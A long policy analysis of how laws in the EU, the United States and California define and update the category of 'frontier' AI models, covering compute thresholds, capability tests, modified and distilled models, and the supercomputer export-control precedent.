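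A model that qualifies through its popularity may not be a frontier model in any ordinary sense. The AI Act is unclear about whether popularity is enough. Its explanatory preamble accepts reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A company with a popular but unremarkable model would surely cite that definition to argue that its model doesn't qualify.

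*Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Once the Commission has designated a model by decision, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons, which might include a rival's much better model.

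The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Its July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, named no designated models. It said the panel of 60 scientists, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had only recently held its first meeting.

### A secret threshold in the United States

The US government tests models for one dangerous ability, hacking, and keeps the threshold secret. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* traces the policy to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, instructs officials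 to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

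Under the order's wording, a model that is very good at biology but poor at hacking is not a covered frontier model. A specialised hacking model could be one even if it was bad at everything else. The combined score in the European proposal would treat these two models very differently because it rewards breadth.

The government finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not disclose its contents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* adds that officials briefed invited companies on it and had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, which would combine a relative definition with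 a danger-based one. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

Smaller developers complain that they cannot tell whether their models count as frontier. They can ask, but an answer about a nearly finished model comes too late to help them plan its training. This uncertainty would matter less if the framework were truly optional, but Mondaq expects that companies may feel unable to refuse. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recalls that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer.

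The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This makes little sense for a definition based on capability, because an open model is at least as dangerous as a closed one with the same hacking skill, and its developer cannot recall it. Some American companies publish their models' parameters, and a review before publication is the last chance to stop a dangerous release. An American review could do little about the Chinese open models that worry American officials, since their developers are unlikely to volunteer. Some of the American companies object to being left out because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

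The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Publishing them could show attackers which techniques the government fears most and let developers train their models to pass or fail them. Leaked questions would also ruin the tests, as they helped to ruin SWE-bench Verified. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that the government can still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. Export controls have worked this way for decades.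 Companies could look up the encryption key length that made a product subject to the rules, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

Hacking ability is harder to specify than key length because it has no agreed unit. De Mooy instead proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by the secret tests. The screen would tell developers whether to expect a review, so smaller companies could plan ahead without seeing the test questions.

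In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither companies nor the government has to disclose a review or its results, so outsiders have no reliable way to learn which models the United States counts as frontier.

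## Telling frontier models apart from other AI software

Before regulators can add up a model's training compute or test its abilities, they have to settle what kind of software it is and where the model ends and the product around it begins. That involves three boundaries, which people often confuse:

- between AI and ordinary software
- between general-purpose models and narrow ones
- between frontier models and all other general-purpose models

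A chess program is AI but narrow. A small chatbot that runs on a phone is general-purpose but nowhere near the frontier.

### AI and ordinary software

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's definition is almost the same. Both allow for different degrees of autonomy and for systems that adapt after release.

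The EU's definition of an AI system depends almost entirely on the word "infers", since a calculator also turns inputs into outputs. The European Commission explained the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the guidelines exclude basic data processing and programs that speed up traditional optimisation methods, such as linear and logistic regression. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of telecommunications software that allocates bandwidth. According to *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*, one sign that a program does only basic data processing is that people have used it in an established way for many years.

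A program that uses logistic regression to learn from a bank's past loans which customers are likely to default may not count as AI, but an expert system that reasons from facts and rules typed in by doctors does, although it has learned nothing from data. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples, and *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, makes a similar complaint. Years of use are also a strange criterion, because any technique would eventually meet it.

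Frontier AI is clearly on the AI side of this boundary, since a large language model infers its outputs on any reading. The software around a model is closer to the boundary, because the code that passes the model's requests to a web browser and returns the results may be ordinary. But the preamble to the EU AI Act explains that a model becomes an AI system once someone adds components such as a user interface, so the combination is AI even if most of the added code is ordinary software.

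### General-purpose and narrow models

The American frontier laws apply only to foundation models. California's definition requires a foundation model to be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the FRONTIER Act repeats these three conditions.

The test has no numbers in it. It is easy to apply to ChatGPT's models or a chess program, but harder to apply to, say, a model trained on the genomes of 100,000 species that can design proteins, predict the effects of mutations and identify microbes. A biologist might call its data broad and its tasks distinct, while a judge might see a single subject. So far this ambiguity has hardly mattered, because specialised biology tools need far less than the 10^26 operations that these laws also require.

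The EU considers a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

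The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from a line in the EU AI Act's preamble that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission also checked eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, and their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 and a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so most general-purpose models above it are not frontier models.

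The language condition exists because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other type of output. A chess or weather model fails this condition regardless of its training compute. A model that only transcribes speech meets both conditions if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, but the European Commission still would not call it general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A broadly capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose. The Commission's FAQ describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", so in disputed cases somebody has to measure generality directly.

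### Scoring generality in four domains

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a way to do this. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, based partly on a standard theory of human intelligence, and choose the four they think most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
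- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out abilities such as moving a body through space, which a model can lack and still be useful for most mental work.

They recommend scoring a model in each domain with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a four-step procedure that uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks.

1. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability, following a written guide. Human reviewers have checked the quality of these ratings.
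2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each ability, the testers work out the share of correct answers at each level of demand. They leave out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a logic puzzle in very difficult prose does not make a poor reader look like a poor reasoner.
4. The model's score for the ability is the level at which it would get half the questions right.

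Suppose a model gets these invented results on logical reasoning:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 12% |

The 50% point is two thirds of the way from level 3 to level 4, so the model scores about 3.7.

Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. A system scoring 3.7 would then get half the questions right at a difficulty that about one person in 5,000 can manage. Checking level 5 directly would take a sample of roughly 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

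The method has advantages over averaging benchmark percentages. When a benchmark becomes too easy, testers can replace it and keep the scale. The ratings also help predict performance on new tasks. Given one question that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, a forecast based on the ratings typically identifies which is which at least 85% of the time.

The last step is to combine the domain scores, for example by averaging them. The study reports averages for 15 models, including these six:

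| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |

Which models qualify depends heavily on the threshold and hardly at all on the type of average. Eight of the 15 models reach 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only o1 reaches 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, though they suggest that 4.0 fits most people's intuitions. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that would qualify at 4.0, but it falls just short by their own figures.

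Llama 3.1 405B also fails to meet the threshold of 4.0, which is a more serious problem. Its training used almost four times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But under the Act only a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk, so the threshold would exempt one of the largest open models from both the duties for general-purpose models and those for models with systemic risk.

A threshold that high measures strength instead of breadth. GPT-3.5 can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about history, none of it especially well, and most people would still call it general-purpose. The word "competently" in the law justifies some minimum level of ability, but a low minimum, combined with a limit on the gap between a model's best and worst domains, would come closer to measuring generality. The current approach risks drawing the same boundary around general-purpose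 models as around frontier models.

### Six hard cases

Suppose Dogwood, the invented model that scores 84, leads the market, and that its training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could use any of these definitions:

- Relative: a general-purpose model counts if it scores within five points of the best, so at least 79.
- Compute: a foundation model counts if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP.
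- Capability: a model counts if it scores 65 or more, a level that the legislature fixed a year ago.

| Case | Relative | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A travel app that sends customers' questions to Dogwood over the internet | No, but Dogwood counts | No, but Dogwood counts | No, but Dogwood counts |
| Poplar, an open-weight model (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, score 80), after a law firm fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
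| A small distilled model (2 × 10^24 FLOP) that scores 70, equal to last year's best | No | No | Yes |
| An agent built on Quince (5 × 10^25 FLOP), which scores 63 alone and 80 with tools | Only if testers include the tools | No | Only if testers include the tools |
| A team of 200 such agents | Only if testers assess the team | No | Only if testers assess the team |
| A model that designs viruses (10^24 FLOP) and cannot take the general test | No | No | Only with a separate test for biological danger |

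The travel app is the easiest case. Its owner has trained nothing, so the duties belong to Dogwood's developer. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, the rules for models continue to apply when a model is part of a system. But if a developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small travel firm in this position would have to assess the model's risks without ever having seen its parameters.

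A model can also be on the EU market without any customer using it directly. The Commission includes models that a company uses for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides. That would arguably cover Fir, the unreleased model from the earlier example, once its maker relied on it to write the software the company sells.

The distilled model is a harder case, and real models resemble it. In the study by Burden and colleagues, the distilled Qwen model, with only 14 billion parameters, outscores GPT-4o, which Hobbhahn and colleagues used as their reference for an advanced model. Training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

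Such totals mostly omit the teacher model's contribution, because the European Commission, like Erben and colleagues, excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission does count the compute a developer uses to generate training data, even data it later discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing that data. New York's repealed clause on distilled models was meant to address this kind of case directly.

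Whether the agent counts as frontier depends on the tools it gets during testing, and Burden and colleagues advise policymakers to specify them. Quince scores 63 if it has too few tools, and it then gets no further scrutiny. If it has too many, the testers may be assessing an agent that nobody has built. A sensible regulator would choose tools that customers can easily get, and update the list.

A team of agents has the same problem, with the added difficulty that the customer usually assembles it, so Quince's developer may never learn that 200 copies are working together. If the customer mixes models from several companies, no single model has the team's ability, and a law about models has no model to apply to. Training compute totals also leave out the compute that the agents use as they work.

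The virus-design model fails every general test because its abilities are narrow, regardless of how dangerous it is. Burden and colleagues would exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The Commission's guidelines give no example from biology, but their treatment of chess and weather models suggests they would exclude it too. The Bletchley wording on narrow AI could include it, as could the lower compute threshold for biological data in President Biden's order if that order were still in force. It makes sense to leave such a model out of the definition of frontier AI, because stretching "general-purpose" to cover it would also cover many harmless scientific tools, but there is less reason to leave it out of the law altogether.

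### When a modified model becomes a new one

All three definitions cover the fine-tuned version of Poplar, but they do not determine who is responsible for it, which depends on whether the law firm has made a new model or only adjusted an existing one.

If a developer changes its own model after the large pre-training run, the European Commission still treats it as the same model. This view is deliberately broad, because techniques such as distillation, merging and quantisation (storing parameters less precisely) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. On a generous reading, a developer's distilled model could count as part of the flagship model's lifecycle rather than as a separate model with its own small training compute total. The guidelines do not settle this, and the rule would be harder to apply to a distilled model that had its own pre-training run.

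When another company makes the changes, the Commission's indicator is whether they took more than one third of the original training compute. If they did, that company becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company has to notify the Commission and assess the risks. The law firm used less than 1% of Poplar's training compute, so it would have none of these duties.

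The threshold is a fraction because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. If a company trains all the parameters, they cancel out:

6 × N × D_new / (6 × N × D_original) = D_new / D_original

In effect, the rule therefore makes a company the provider of a modified model if the new training data is more than a third as large as the original data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming the provider of the modified model.

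If a company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had kept Llama's figures secret, companies modifying Llama would have faced a limit about a quarter as high.

Modifications can also accumulate. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, and each adds a fifth of the compute used so far. The total training compute is then about two and a half times what it was before the first modification. None of the five companies becomes a provider if "original model" means the one that each company started from.

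A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses modify existing models and should not bear every duty for a small change. That is reasonable for a law firm, but a small amount of training can matter a great deal if it removes a model's refusals or teaches it virology. The guidelines partly allow for this because they call the one-third figure indicative and base the test on a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ presents the figure more like a firm rule.

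Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would judge the model by how much its behaviour has changed. Their preferred method reuses the four domain scores. If C_o,i is the original model's score in domain i and C_a,i is the altered model's, the distance between the models is

d = Σ |C_o,i − C_a,i|

Suppose the original model scores 4.0 in each of four domains. One modified version gains 0.3 in every domain, and another gains 1.2 in reasoning alone. Summing the changes puts both versions at a distance of 1.2 from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered using only the largest single change, which would be 0.3 for the first version and 1.2 for the second. They prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a regulator that kept comparing new versions with the original would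 detect the combined changes made by all five companies.

The other method compares the two models' answers question by question. Two models can earn the same score with different answers, and some agreement happens by chance. If each model gets 80% of four-option questions right, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, the adjusted similarity is

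(0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71

A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. A regulator could treat the modified model as new if the similarity fell below some limit.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limit for either method because they consider it a policy choice. They favour the domain scores because general-purpose models are supposed to handle many tasks, but they acknowledge that these scores would barely change if a model improved at only a few. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI. Fine-tuning a model on virology might leave all four scores almost unchanged, and so might training that makes it willing to help with an attack it could already have planned. A question-by-question comparison on dangerous subjects would be more likely to detect the effect of the virology training. To detect the change in willingness, testers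 would need to measure what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to future work.

### Rules for models and rules for systems

Neither method would treat the agent built on Quince as a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues list better prompts, tools and multiple copies among the changes that don't alter the underlying model. A chatbot that remembers facts about its user is also the same model with different input, but a model that keeps training on its users' feedback does change.

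This is a sound way to define a model, but it creates a growing problem for the frontier laws because they apply to models, while what a user can accomplish depends more and more on the tools a model has, how many copies run and for how long.

For models that already count as frontier, the problem is manageable. The EU requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep assessing it after release, so Dogwood's developer would have to take new tools into account. The "substantial modification" clause in the U.S. House of Representatives draft has a similar effect, because it covers a new feature that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model has not changed. It is also practical to regulate a few developers whose models run inside thousands of products instead of regulating every product.

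None of this applies to Quince, which does not count as frontier on its own. Lawmakers could extend the definition to systems, as the Seoul commitments do, but a broad version would count every travel app that uses Dogwood as frontier AI. A narrower version would cover a system only if it performs above the threshold and the model inside it does not already count. That would cover the Quince agent but not the travel app. But the agent's builders might be three people who cannot test it properly, and a regulator might never hear of them.

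Rules on the use of AI can address some harms, such as discrimination, as Maldonado proposes. Existing examples include Colorado's statute on automated decisions, similar rules in California and amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act. Under such rules, an employer that screens job applicants with AI can have the same duties whether the software runs on Dogwood or on a much weaker model.

Rules based on how a system is used also have unclear boundaries. The EU sorts AI systems into risk tiers partly by their intended purpose, but the Brussels think tank CERRE warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that this purpose is harder to identify for general-purpose and agentic systems. A system can also move into a higher tier when someone puts it to a new use. For example, an agent that books flights might later be used to rank job applicants, even if its builder planned for neither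 use.

Rules about use also work best on people who intend to obey the law. An employer will fill in an impact assessment, but someone who sends 200 agents to break into a hospital's network is already committing a crime, and another rule will not stop them. To address that kind of danger, a law has to bind whoever supplies the capability, which may be the model's developer, the company that hosts it or the builder of the agent.

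## How a legal definition is kept up to date

A fixed threshold lets developers know their duties before training starts, but it soon covers the wrong models. Updating the threshold corrects this, but it may then change while a developer is halfway through a run. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows about 14% a month, so each month of notice before a change makes the new threshold slightly less accurate by the time it applies.

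### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has had this problem before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes, and it defined them by MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures a machine's speed, while training compute is a total, but both count operations as a proxy for what someone could do with them. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the threshold changed. These were the main steps:

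| Year | Speed above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 12,300 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

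The procedure for raising the threshold could not keep up with faster computers. A 1998 US law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to certain countries. The President could raise this speed threshold, but the change could not take effect until six months after he had justified it to Congress. An increase announced in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000. That same day, the Clinton administration announced another increase, which took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later, it notified Congress of more changes.

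Officials also tended to set the threshold by what was on the market. The 2002 figure of 190,000 MTOPS was the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, and the chip's arrival reportedly prompted the increase. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the government had based such decisions on which computers were available and had not clearly explained which security interests the controls protected at each speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the 2002 increase. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest justification still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

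The measure itself then stopped working, because customers could link many ordinary computers, each below the threshold, into a cluster that exceeded it. A study commissioned by the Departments of Commerce and Defense had concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls, but he kept them because the 1998 law required them. The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 in 2003 against repealing those requirements, and the government did not replace MTOPS with a new formula until February 2006. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best".

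Officials could raise the threshold, if slowly, but they took more than a decade to replace the measure it was based on. Frontier AI laws could face the same problem, because distillation and inference compute are already weakening the link between training compute and capability.

### Who can change today's thresholds

| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
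| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | When necessary |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An official in the Commerce Department | Up only | Review at least every two years |

The European Commission has the widest power. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, it must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, a type of rule that it can make without new legislation. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it has some power over what is measured as well as where the threshold is set.

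The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the threshold, presumably one clearer than the right the Act already gives developers to contest the presumption. The Commission promised to brief governments that September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The threshold still appeared to be 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026.

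The EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, but kept the original dates for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of these models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

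That would amount to an unofficial higher threshold. It would save the Commission time, but a developer with an ordinary model above 10^25 FLOP would still have all the legal duties and would have to guess whether the Commission would enforce them. A formal amendment would be fairer. However, the Act's wording doesn't settle whether to raise or lower the threshold. It gives "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for amending it, and those improvements make models below 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is an argument for lowering it.

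### California's yearly advice

California's legislature kept the power to decide which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust this by regulation. Legislators removed that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and asked the Department of Technology to make recommendations instead.

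The law gives the department a relative aim, even though the current definition is a fixed threshold. "Frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier. The California Department of Technology lists five things it has to take into account:

- thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, matching any federal legal definition that suits the state law's purposes
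- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who and what is covered
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer

The last three items favour a count of operations. A capability test gives little early notice, and a comparison with rival models gives little early notice and is also complicated. The easiest course for the department would therefore be to recommend a higher threshold, particularly as more models exceed 10^26 operations. The first item may not help much for now, because the federal test for "covered frontier models" is classified.

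The department accepted submissions until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them with the senders' names. By early December it did not appear to have released the submissions or its report.

Even if the legislature received a prompt recommendation in January 2027 and passed a bill that autumn, the new definition would normally not take effect until January 2028. By then, the largest training run would be about five times as large as when the department gave its advice. New York and Illinois, which copied California's definition, would have to pass their own amendments to keep the three definitions the same.

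### A power that only goes up

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation. The official would have to choose the level most likely to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, accounting for cheaper training, better algorithms and inflation. An increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule was published. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run would more than double during that wait, and it would grow 25-fold between reviews if the official reviewed the threshold only every two years.

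However, once better algorithms let developers match a dangerous model with less compute, following the instruction to cover dangerous models would require a lower threshold. Only Congress, not the official, would have the power to set one.

A mistake would also be hard to undo. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 and a new training method then made models at 2 × 10^26 dangerous, the official could not lower it again on the plain wording. A careful official might therefore hesitate to raise it at all, which would leave many harmless models covered.

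The restriction gives developers certainty. A company training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would know that no regulator could bring it under the law by changing the threshold. That certainty has some value to investors, but the restriction also prevents the kind of update that a discovery of new dangers would require. A better way to protect companies would be to let regulators lower the threshold with notice, and to exempt training runs already under way from any new duties that apply before release.

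The bill may change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a rewritten version on 19 November 2026, but the full text was not yet public. The rewrite would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law. A state could then presumably set a lower threshold than the federal one, and the one-way power would matter less.

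### What Congress can leave to an agency

Congress could give an agency much broader power, for example by writing a general definition into law and letting the agency fill in the details. Agencies usually have more technical expertise than legislators and can change a regulation more easily than Congress can change a statute. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days for the rule to take effect, which takes between several months and several years in all. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds more months. An agency can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or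 set a deadline.

A company that dislikes the new definition can then challenge it in court, and three legal doctrines limit what the agency can do.

Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what such statutes mean, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

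A dispute about motors shows the difference. Federal law regulates "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and upheld the department's definition as reasonable. Today a court might instead decide which side had the better reading of "small".

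"Frontier" is at least as vague as "small". The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose Congress passed a similar clause without saying who should work out the equivalent compute each year. If an agency announced that the figure was now 10^25, a developer could ask a court to reject it. Congress can largely avoid this problem by explicitly authorizing the agency to set the figure.

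Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency. The test is lenient in practice. A statute only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes in just two decisions, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. A law that told an agency to define "frontier model" however it liked could be struck down under that test.

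Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first applied the doctrine by name in 2022, when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a newly invented kind of AI that needs little compute. A court could decide that Congress had never clearly authorised this expansion.

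Congress could give an agency a narrow power to change one number, which should survive in court but would be of little use if training compute became outdated as a measure, as MTOPS did. A broader power could accommodate a new kind of AI but would be easier to challenge. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on relevant capabilities and a process for updating it. If Congress does so, it should state explicitly that the agency may replace the measure as well as the number, and specify which dangers the replacement has to track.

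### A threshold tied to the largest training run

Congress could avoid some of these problems by putting a formula in the statute. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. The threshold would then rise automatically as training runs grew.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models such a rule would cover. The method has four steps:

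1. Project the total compute used for AI. Kumar and Manning had one estimate of 3.4-fold growth a year and another of 6.3-fold. They gave the first three times as much weight, which makes about 4.1.
2. Set aside the share that goes to training released models: 40% in 2025 and 2026, then 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, running experiments and other work.
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.
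4. Assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

The forecast gives running totals for fixed thresholds and yearly counts for the moving threshold. To make them comparable, the first two rows of this table show the yearly increase in the median total.

| New models each year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
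|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Kumar and Manning took the 10^26 figure from a Biden-era export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The Commerce Department formally rescinded that rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but the state laws use the same number.

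A regulator could plan its staffing around 15 new models a year much more easily than around a number that keeps growing. But the steadiness comes largely from the assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it are on average a fraction a of its size. If those models together take 90% of the compute, their number is roughly

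n ≈ 0.9 / (s × a)

With s at 16% and a at 40%, n is about 14. The formula does not include total compute, so the count stays the same however fast the industry grows. The count does change if the industry becomes more or less concentrated. If several more companies trained models at the top scale and s fell to 8%, the count would double to 28.

Past counts were less steady than the forecast's medians suggest. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four fall inside the forecast's 90% ranges, but this is a fairly easy test, since Kumar and Manning had fitted their method to data from the same years. The 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35 models. The underlying database includes only notable models, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

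### Notice, and who knows the largest run

A threshold of this kind does not have to change daily. In an example from the forecast, a regulator records the training compute of the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and the rule covers any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model on 1 January took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP until the end of March.

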